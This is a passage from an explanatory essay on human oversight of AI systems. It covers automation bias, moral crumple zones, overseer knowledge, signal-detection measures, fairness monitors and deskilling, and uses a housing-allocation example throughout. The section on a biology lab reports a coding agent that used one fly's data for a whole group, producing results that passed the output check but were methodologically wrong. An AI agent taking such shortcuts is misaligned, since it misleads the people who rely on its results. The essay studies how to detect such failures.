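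Green also argues that oversight policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing and relied on their discretion to guard against its weaknesses. Psychological research supports this concern. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and this may be true even when the human's role is purely symbolic.

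Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with *institutional* oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Then the public must be able to review these justifications, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The city would have to explain why a forecast of emergency room visits and jail bookings is a fair basis for allocating flats. It would also have to show, before the launch, that caseworkers catch the system's errors. At present, the burden tends to fall on critics to show, after a system is already in use, that its oversight fails.

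The policies that Green criticised are still spreading. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who can't prevent a failure may still get the blame for it. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match and officials blamed the mistake on poor police work. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame, despite having had limited control.

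One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings operators relied on suggested there was too much water. The operators shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. News reports focused on the operators' errors, although a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

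Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to ending the analysis there. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the operators had causal power without epistemic access, so they did not meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and charges against the driver were possible. This is a harder case than Three Mile Island, because the driver may have been looking at a phone. But Elish argues that people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly from a machine, so it is reasonable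 to ask whether anyone should have given the driver that job.

Certification rules can create a crumple zone in advance by making it likely that the human will be blamed for a failure. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can be said to have malfunctioned. Article 14 carries a similar risk. Once a software firm has supplied an interface through which a suitable person could oversee the system, it becomes easy to blame the caseworker for whatever goes wrong next.

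Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which they could apparently have done something. If this is right, the caseworker is unlikely to be blamed for a disparity in average scores that develops slowly, but is at more risk if one man with a low score dies outside in January and her name is on the approval.

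Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and overseers may judge their own part in a failure differently than the public does. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

### Replies to the critics

The evidence against overseers is mixed. Green acknowledges a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's erroneous scores. Sterz and colleagues add that better design can make the human's task more manageable. In one method, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, it is accepted automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and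 machines together did better when the person had to choose from this set. Strictly speaking, this person is in the loop rather than overseeing the system, but the method shows that people can contribute to an accurate system when it directs them to the cases where they are needed.

Another reply is that both critics and legislators expect too much of one person. In-Mind treats oversight as one layer of risk management, possibly the last, and recommends deciding what it is for before assigning anyone to it. The doctor may be poor at correcting DocBot's diagnoses but still be valuable because patients can question her and contest a decision, provided she can explain and change it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, likewise says oversight is necessary but risks becoming an illusion of control. It recommends building control into an organisation's structure, including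 stress tests with incentives attached, instead of approving outputs as they arrive.

These replies weaken the case for abandoning human oversight, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands. They don't need to, because that demand is compatible with the account of Sterz and colleagues. Their four conditions suggest what an agency should have to show. The city could count how often a caseworker's override changes a placement, plant wrong scores to see whether she notices them, compare her detection rates at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon, and check her overrides for differences between groups.

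The public stage of Green's proposal is more vulnerable because, if the mere presence of a human reassures people, residents may vote for a scoring system because a caseworker signs off on it, whether or not she can catch its errors. Public approval can authorize the city to use the system, but it isn't evidence that the caseworker can oversee it. The city should therefore have to publish its test results before the vote. If it has none, it should not be allowed to present her signature as a safeguard or blame her when the score is wrong.

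## The kinds of knowledge an overseer needs

A test with planted errors would measure how many wrong scores the city's caseworker misses, but it wouldn't show what she needed to know to catch them. Sterz and colleagues partly answer that question when they explain epistemic access, their condition that an overseer must know enough about the situation. An overseer will typically need to understand what the system is doing and what state it is in, the possible risks and benefits, how to influence the system, what effects each intervention would have, and which of those effects would be best. Some risks also call for knowledge of norms, social life or culture. If we add expertise in the field, which Sterz and colleagues treat as improving epistemic access, and awareness of one's own biases, we get six kinds of knowledge. An overseer who lacks any one of them tends to miss a particular kind of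 error.

### What gets through without each kind

A man with schizophrenia has not seen a doctor for a year. The county's records show no recent hospital visits, so the system gives him a score of 2. A psychiatrist would suspect that he has stopped taking his medication and may soon be admitted to a mental health ward, which is one of the outcomes the score is meant to predict. Someone without *domain expertise*, in this case knowledge of mental illness, could easily take the year without visits as a sign that he is stable.

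The same psychiatrist may miss the problem when a woman who moved to the county three weeks ago also gets a 2, because nothing about her is clinically odd. Her score is low because the system counts events in county records and she doesn't have any yet. Distrusting the score takes *system knowledge*, which means knowing what this particular tool can do and where it fails. The former applicant's knowledge of the sofa problem is also system knowledge, so a person can have some of it without any training in AI.

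Now suppose the hospital's data stopped arriving on Tuesday night. A caseworker who knows both homelessness and the system well will still approve Wednesday's scores, which are too low for anyone admitted since then, unless somebody tells her about the fault. She lacks *awareness of the present situation*. Bainbridge's operators came in early to develop this awareness, a feel for the state of the plant. A warning at the top of the caseworker's screen could supply it, but a training course can't, because it goes out of date within hours.

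An overseer needs *knowledge of rules and values* to spot scores that are accurate but still wrong. A woman has twice refused a place in a shelter because a former partner stays there. The system gives her a lower score because people who refuse shelter places turn up less often in emergency rooms. Suppose the city's rules forbid holding a refusal against anyone. A caseworker who checks only whether the forecast is plausible will let this score through.

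She should also be able to tell from this knowledge which decisions aren't hers to make. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts it as a false alarm when someone holds up or refuses work that breaks no written rule. On this view, they should instead raise the matter with the person whose decision it is. If the caseworker merely disagrees with a lawful priority, she should take it to her manager rather than quietly correct it one applicant at a time.

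An overseer can also recognise a wrong score but correct it in a way that does harm. Suppose the city ranks people with equal scores by application date, and re-entering an application gives it a new date. A caseworker who re-enters the sofa applicant's form to fix the tick-box raises his score from 3 to 6, but puts him behind everyone else with a 6. If she had filed a special request, he would have kept his original date. She lacked *knowledge of what an intervention will do*. This includes its effects on other people, since there are too few flats and moving one applicant up the list moves someone else down.

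Finally, anyone who reads a score of 3 before opening the file will tend to notice the facts that fit a 3. Sterz and colleagues describe this anchoring effect and mention showing overseers the output only after they have made up their own minds. A caseworker with *knowledge of their own biases* has a reason to accept that extra step.

She could also be biased against the system's scores. CNIL's *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority, describes research that finds two opposite tendencies, to accept what an algorithm recommends and to reject it, both of which can produce errors. Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have found the tendency to reject in experts as well as lay people, even where the algorithm was demonstrably more accurate. Article 14 mentions only excessive trust, so an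 overseer whose training follows it closely could overcorrect and start rejecting good scores. Warnings do seem to have some value, though. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that people who had been told the AI could be wrong took on less of its bias.

Hardly anyone will have all six kinds of knowledge. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that thorough answers required people with expertise in the field, the technology, and AI governance and ethics. In the housing office, the analyst is most likely to notice the missing hospital data and the psychiatrist is most likely to worry about the quiet year, but this only helps if they tell the caseworker before she approves the score.

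### Monitoring as signal detection

An overseer who knows more won't necessarily intervene more. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates knowing more from intervening more using signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is evidence that an output is wrong. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs the overseer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs she flags.

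These rates depend on two things. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence she wants before she flags anything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker call the resulting tendency her response bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

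c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many she flags. A higher c means she is more reluctant to flag.

In an invented example, a caseworker reviews 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong. She flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, so she catches 35 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Her d′ is 0.524 − (−1.282), or about 1.81.

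Her manager then complains about needless flags, and she starts flagging only the cases she is nearly sure about. Her false-alarm rate falls to 2%. She hasn't forgotten anything, so her d′ is still 1.81. Since z(2%) is −2.054, the z of her hit rate is 1.806 − 2.054 = −0.248. That gives a hit rate of about 40%, so she now catches only about 20 of the 50 errors.

Suppose the city instead responds to the complaint by teaching her about the sofa problem and the missing records of new arrivals, and this raises her d′ to 2.5. She can then keep false alarms down to 2% and still catch about 34 errors.

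| Invented example | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Wrong outputs left if every flag reverses a yes-or-no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 1.81 | 0.38 | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| After the complaint | 1.81 | 1.15 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| After training | 2.50 | 0.80 | 34 | 19 | 35 |

The manager's complaint led the caseworker to catch 15 fewer errors, but it didn't change what she knew. A city that looked only at her hit rate might conclude that she needed a course on homelessness, when she needed a manager who tolerated false alarms. A fall in detected errors doesn't show whether an overseer's knowledge or her willingness to intervene has changed.

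Many things can shift an overseer's criterion, including the interface. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand when they doubt they could explain the override well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people test hypotheses, and warns that equal accuracy can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand. Domain expertise did not make people immune to this shift.

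The last column of the table shows why the handling of flags matters. If the outputs were yes-or-no recommendations and each flag automatically reversed one, the caseworker's original, more vigilant approach would leave 110 wrong outputs, more than twice as many as with no checking. Her 95 false alarms are acceptable only if a flag leads to a second review.

Whether the extra false alarms are worth the time is partly a question of values. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which has an overseer demand more evidence when errors are rare and less when a missed error does more harm. Going back to the caseworker's original threshold would catch 15 more errors but raise 76 more false alarms, or about five for each additional error caught. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to check and a missed error can leave someone outside all winter,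 the city should readily accept the extra false alarms.

Measuring d′ in a real office would be harder than this example suggests. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for wrong outputs and another of equal width for correct ones. They also fail when an overseer catches every planted error, because z(100%) is infinite. One remedy is to add half a hit to the number of hits and one error to the number of planted errors, so a caseworker who catches all five gets a hit rate of 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Five errors give only a rough estimate, so the city would need to repeat the test before judging anyone by it.

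### Unfairness that a single case does not reveal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the same framework to unfair outputs. This takes an extra step, because someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs count as errors. Even then, an individual case may contain no sign that the output is unfair.

Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the AI Monster*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary university employee named Unica. She oversees a system that scores applicants to a doctoral programme on three facts: the ranking of their last university, their grade average and a test result. When an applicant gets a low score, Unica can see all three facts, but whether the score is unfair depends on what the system would have given a very similar applicant, and perhaps no such person has applied.

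Baum and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that takes each real applicant and searches for hypothetical ones with similar data but a very different score. Under their test of *individual fairness*, the gap between two applicants' scores must not exceed a limit that depends on how much the applicants differ. Before the monitor can run, somebody has to decide how to measure the difference between two applicants and between two scores, and how large a gap to allow. These choices require knowledge of values as well as statistics. Unica also has to judge whether any gap the monitor reports is justified.

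In the housing office, a monitor like this might show that an applicant who scored 4 would have scored 8 with a different postcode. It probably wouldn't help the applicant on a friend's sofa, because Baum and colleagues designed it to find unfairness that the system itself introduces, and his problem comes from the form. The monitor would compare him with other people recorded as having "accommodation" and might find that the system treats them all alike.

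*Group fairness* concerns differences between whole groups, such as the racial disparity in the Los Angeles housing scores. To assess it, an overseer needs totals from many cases and has to know how to interpret them. Suppose 80 men and 40 women apply for flats, and 20 of each get one. A list of the successful applicants looks balanced, while a list of the unsuccessful ones has 60 men and 20 women and looks biased against men. Both lists describe the same decisions, in which 25% of the men and 50% of the women got a flat. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgements depend on which list they see. People expect equal numbers in that list and overlook what they could infer about the other. The effect appeared in American, Asian and European samples, whether or not the decision-maker was actually discriminating.

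An experiment described by the EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests that professionals have trouble recognising unfair advice. Human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the system whether or not its developers had programmed it for fairness. The unfairness may have been hard to see from individual recommendations, or the participants may have noticed it and not minded. The analyst, who has the data to look for patterns of unfairness, could tell the caseworker which groups' scores to distrust.

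### AI agents in a biology laboratory

With AI agents, an overseer may have to judge a long series of steps as well as the final output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines this in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. The team runs an agent on a task, then reviews its output and the record of its steps.

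Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight of agents has four components:

- *Knowledge* of what the system can do, how it works and how it fails.
- *Observation* of its intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as its output.
- *Control* over what it may do, for example by limiting its access to data.
- *Intervention* in time to pause, redirect or undo its work.

Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while control and intervention roughly correspond to what they call causal power. Passi and Singh stress that intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the agents they observed, developers had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable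 account of what an agent has done.

Overseers need to observe an agent's work because of what Passi and Singh call the *goal-plan-execution gap*. A user gives the agent a goal, the agent's language model turns the goal into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan with software tools. The work can depart from what the user wanted if the agent misreads the goal while planning, or makes a sensible plan but takes a shortcut while carrying it out.

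In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin of error, and the researchers at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. The project's lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were right because that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

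Even careful checking of the final numbers would not have exposed this shortcut, because they looked just as they would have if the agent had done the work properly. In signal detection terms, anyone who checked only the output had zero sensitivity to this error. The researchers found it because they had a record of the steps and knew how biologists are supposed to treat variation between animals. The shortcut still mattered, because the same procedure would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

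Another task shows how domain expertise and system knowledge can each catch errors the other misses. The agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher knew that a fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could see from a graph of their positions whether the analysis still resembled walking. But the agent might pass data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If it ignores the difference, every label shifts by one video frame. The legs on the graph still alternate and the code runs without errors, so a biologist who didn't know about the numbering could easily approve the result.

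Giving an overseer more information does not necessarily help her observe the system. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, so a user checking how they reached the answer would have had to read something about as long as a research paper. Passi and Singh recommend that developers show users the few cues that matter for the task, as the graph of leg positions did for the lead researcher. Whoever chooses those cues must know the field well.

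The laboratory also debated how much of the method to write into the instructions. Sparse instructions leave the agent to fill in more of the method, and it may get it wrong. Detailed instructions prevent some of these mistakes but require the scientist to foresee every important step, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, while the detailed version cost more to run. An overseer of agents therefore needs some of her knowledge before the work starts, when she decides what to specify.

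Passi and Singh observed a team whose job was to look for failures, and they don't estimate how common such failures are. These failures will probably become rarer as agents improve. Passi and Singh point out that this could make oversight harder, because people become complacent with a system that nearly always works. Few ordinary users also seem likely to review the steps behind a result that has already passed.

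### Practising value judgement

Knowledge of rules and values is harder to teach than the numbering of video frames, as the university tutors' disagreements about their learning assistant suggest. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) propose practising this kind of judgement in groups. A moral exercise is a structured discussion of a concrete AI system, using a method they adapted from how early monastic communities made decisions. It is meant to develop participants' ability to notice what is at stake and weigh other people's views, rather than teach them what is right.

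In the full version, each participant privately writes down the risks they see in a system and picks the most important one, then does the same for recommendations. The participants sit in a circle and read their choices aloud without explanation, while the others write down what they hear. Each participant then picks one recommendation made by someone else. Finally, small groups agree on a shortlist and are instructed to look for isolated views worth keeping as well as popular ones.

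Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots between June and December 2024. The first involved 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, who spent four hours on an AI assistant their company was developing. They recommended a multidisciplinary committee to monitor the assistant's quality, and the company used a report of the results when developing it further. Participants gave the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection, and all fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession.

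The other two pilots lasted 90 minutes each and left out the group shortlist. Twenty participants at a research workshop in Germany discussed a fictional AI tutor. They tended to use stock phrases such as "checking for bias" and "human in the loop", perhaps because the system didn't affect their own lives. Fifteen students at a German university discussed a similar tutor from the point of view of people who might have to use it, and many wrote in the first person about their hopes and worries. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy.

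The housing office could use such an exercise to reveal disagreements before they affect applicants. Caseworkers might discover, for instance, that they split evenly on whether to put a pregnant woman ahead of an older man with more hospital visits. Someone with authority would still have to settle the question. Some participants in the pilots asked what guaranteed that the group's recommendations were morally correct, and Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that the quality of a decision process is easier to judge than the correctness of a moral decision. That answer is fair for a discussion group but not quite enough for an overseer, who has to approve or reject a particular score.

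There is also no evidence yet that the exercises make anyone a better overseer. The high ratings show only that the employees found the exercise worthwhile. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves and relied on worksheets, feedback and their own observations. They didn't test whether participants became better at spotting unfair outputs or whether any effect lasted, and they acknowledge that the impact on people is difficult to measure.

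### Whether overseers are asked to learn too much

The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst objects to preparing doctors for AI oversight through training courses, which a list of six kinds of knowledge could easily become. Her commentary, *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), draws on workshops and ethnographic research in hospitals. To meet the demand for ethical AI, doctors must keep taking "digital literacy" training on top of an already heavy workload. The training also creates a false sense of security, because it does not make doctors software specialists. Some still can't rebut an AI system's output or understand how its algorithms work. In van Voorst's view, making the doctor the "human overseer" turns a complex ethical problem into a matter of individual responsibility.

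Other writers on medical AI argue that clinicians do need to know about the systems they use. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific technical skills, including understanding how models behave and what kinds of errors they make.

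Much of this disagreement depends on what "knowledge of the system" means. A radiologist overseeing a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans needs to know whether it tends to miss small bleeds when the patient has moved during the scan, but not how engineers train a neural network. General training in AI may never cover the effect of movement, but she could learn about it in a minute from a short note by whoever tests the tool at her hospital. Van Voorst's objection is persuasive against general training but much less so against a note like this.

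However, such a note covers only known failures. New ones will appear, and even if the radiologist notices one, she may lack the technical knowledge to explain it. The hospital therefore needs someone else who can investigate, and it should not treat her training certificate as a substitute. If nobody at the hospital can tell when the tool is wrong, more courses for its doctors are unlikely to help, and the hospital should question whether to use the tool at all.

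The same division of labour would suit the housing office. The analyst could keep a one-page list of the system's known failures, starting with the sofa problem and the missing records of new arrivals, and update it whenever a caseworker reports something odd. The caseworker would need an hour to learn the list and some practice applying it to cases with planted errors. She could leave the mathematics of the scoring model to the analyst.

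## How well professional expertise protects against AI errors

Organisations often rely on professional expertise to catch failures that aren't yet on the analyst's list. They reason that someone who knows the task will notice and correct the AI's errors, so experts should do the overseeing. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them.

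The argument that professional expertise protects against AI errors requires several conditions to hold together. The expert must be able to do the task well without help. She must still notice an error when looking at the system's answer, and trust her own judgement enough to overrule it. She must keep her skill after years of letting the system do much of the work. She must also have knowledge the system lacks in order to correct it.

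### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

The most direct recent test is an experiment in Germany by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors (who work under supervision) and 11 experienced physicians.

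The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. They then edited its advice by hand so that, over four blocks of ten sounds, it was right for nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also showed each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

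Half the physicians saw the advice before they heard the sound. The other half had to listen and give their own answer first, and could revise it after seeing the advice. The second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves before they can rely on a machine. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) had reported that such procedures can reduce overreliance on AI, and Schlicker and colleagues expected the same here.

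In the first block the physicians got 81% right and the system got 90%, so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. By the last block their accuracy had fallen to 58%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. In the three blocks where the system was unreliable, they did better than the system but worse than physicians working unaided. The unaided results come from the first answers of the group that had to judge before seeing the advice. Those answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, so the physicians could still do the task, and it was the bad advice that lowered their accuracy.

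Judging first did not help. The two groups performed about equally over the whole experiment, but in the last block the group that judged first got only 52% right, against 65% for the others. This is odd because in that block the system always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so any physician who disagreed with it was right. Anyone who changed an answer to match the advice replaced a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one. With 24 people in each group, it would be rash to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on it.

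Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Among the physicians who judged first, confidence in their own initial answers fell over the blocks, although those answers were no less accurate. It also fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% caused this.

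If the physicians believed the system was right 96% of the time, they were reasonable to defer to it in most disagreements. When a doctor disagrees with such a system, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she should overrule it only if she was more than 96% sure of her answer beforehand. Few people are that sure about a faint murmur. The physicians' mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure.

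The physicians would have had to count their disagreements with the system to stop believing it. A physician who is right about 80% of the time unaided should expect to disagree with the system on two or three of the first ten sounds, four or five of the next ten, five of the ten after that and eight of the last ten. Someone concentrating on heart murmurs can easily miss the increase from three disagreements to four. A counter on the screen would show it, and a hospital that pooled the counts of all its doctors would see the change much sooner than any one of them. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers, with tools to track a system across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

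The physicians had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, so they may have done worse than they would in a clinic, but they were also not tired or interrupted. The system deteriorated within 40 sounds and in the same order for everyone, while a real fault might be subtler or intermittent. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so their effects there can't be separated.

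### Experienced professionals and novices

The experienced physicians did not resist bad advice better than the students. Schlicker and colleagues reached the same conclusions after accounting for work experience and self-rated skill with heart sounds. But the study included only 11 experienced physicians, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

Older research also suggests that expertise offers little protection. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect system advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Physicians reading electrocardiograms were more accurate with correct advice than without any, but far less accurate on the occasions when the advice was wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots either missed problems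 that the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. They made these errors about 55% of the time, even when they had the information needed to catch them.

These findings are evidence of automation bias among people who were good at their jobs, but their expertise still gave them some protection. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the physicians rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations. Someone who had never learned what a murmur sounds like would have had no grounds for rejecting any of them. However, the official advice assumes that expertise protects far more than this.

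A trial of colonoscopies had a result more favourable to experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies each, and the other seven had each done between 100 and 1,000.

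| Share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI changed what the novices found but made no significant difference to what the experts found. The experts may have already seen what the AI marked and relied on their own observations, which is what a hospital wants from an overseer, or they may have ignored the AI. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance. A few doctors also found its sound signal disturbing. The researchers didn't give anyone wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether the experts' independence would have protected their patients from a faulty system.

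The same figures are evidence against choosing overseers by length of service, because the novices found more polyps than the experts in every phase. The novices may have overestimated the size of small polyps or looked more carefully, and the two groups saw somewhat different patients. Among the six experienced doctors, the detection rate before AI ranged from under 12% to over 37%. Some of that spread must reflect differences between their patients, but a hospital choosing an overseer would do better to look at detection rates than at years in the job.

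Experts who rely on their own judgment can also make errors by disregarding an AI that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five board-certified cardiologists read 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half of them showing a severely narrowed aortic valve. Unaided, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI had flagged every one of those cases as highly probable, yet with its help the cardiologists misdiagnosed only slightly fewer. Most of the errors were in patients whose narrowed valve produced a deceptively low pressure difference, and these errors persisted with the AI's help. The cardiologists did become faster and more consistent, and they referred patients more appropriately. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the general pattern, in which clinicians dismiss accurate recommendations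 that contradict their first impressions and accept wrong ones that agree with them.

Professionals' expertise also tends to be narrower than their job titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts over-rely on AI especially when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Some programmers they describe treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The city's psychiatrist is in the same position when she moves from the file of a man with schizophrenia to that of a couple who lost their home after a redundancy. She has much less expertise to apply to the second file, and nothing on the screen indicates this.

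### Deskilling

An expert who catches errors today may not catch them in five years. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become an inexperienced one. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to do the work by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine operation. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and believe that this problem applies fully to AI agents.

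The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI, and raises the question of when she loses her instinct for noticing that someone has strategically left out a clause.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres began using a polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could compare the same doctors' unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

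Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days when the AI was off. This fall of about a fifth remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, which was still lower than the doctors' rate a few months earlier without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Many earlier trials found that AI raised detection, but Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, part of that apparent benefit may come from poorer performance in the comparison group.

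This result calls for caution because the before-and-after comparison was not randomised and a lot changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they use AI. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which would be expected if those starting rates were high partly by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the effect.

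The Norwegian trial found no such loss. After Pedersen and colleagues withdrew the AI, the experienced doctors' detection rate was about the same as at the start. The uncertainty range rules out a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted slightly different things. The trial is less informative about the novices, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

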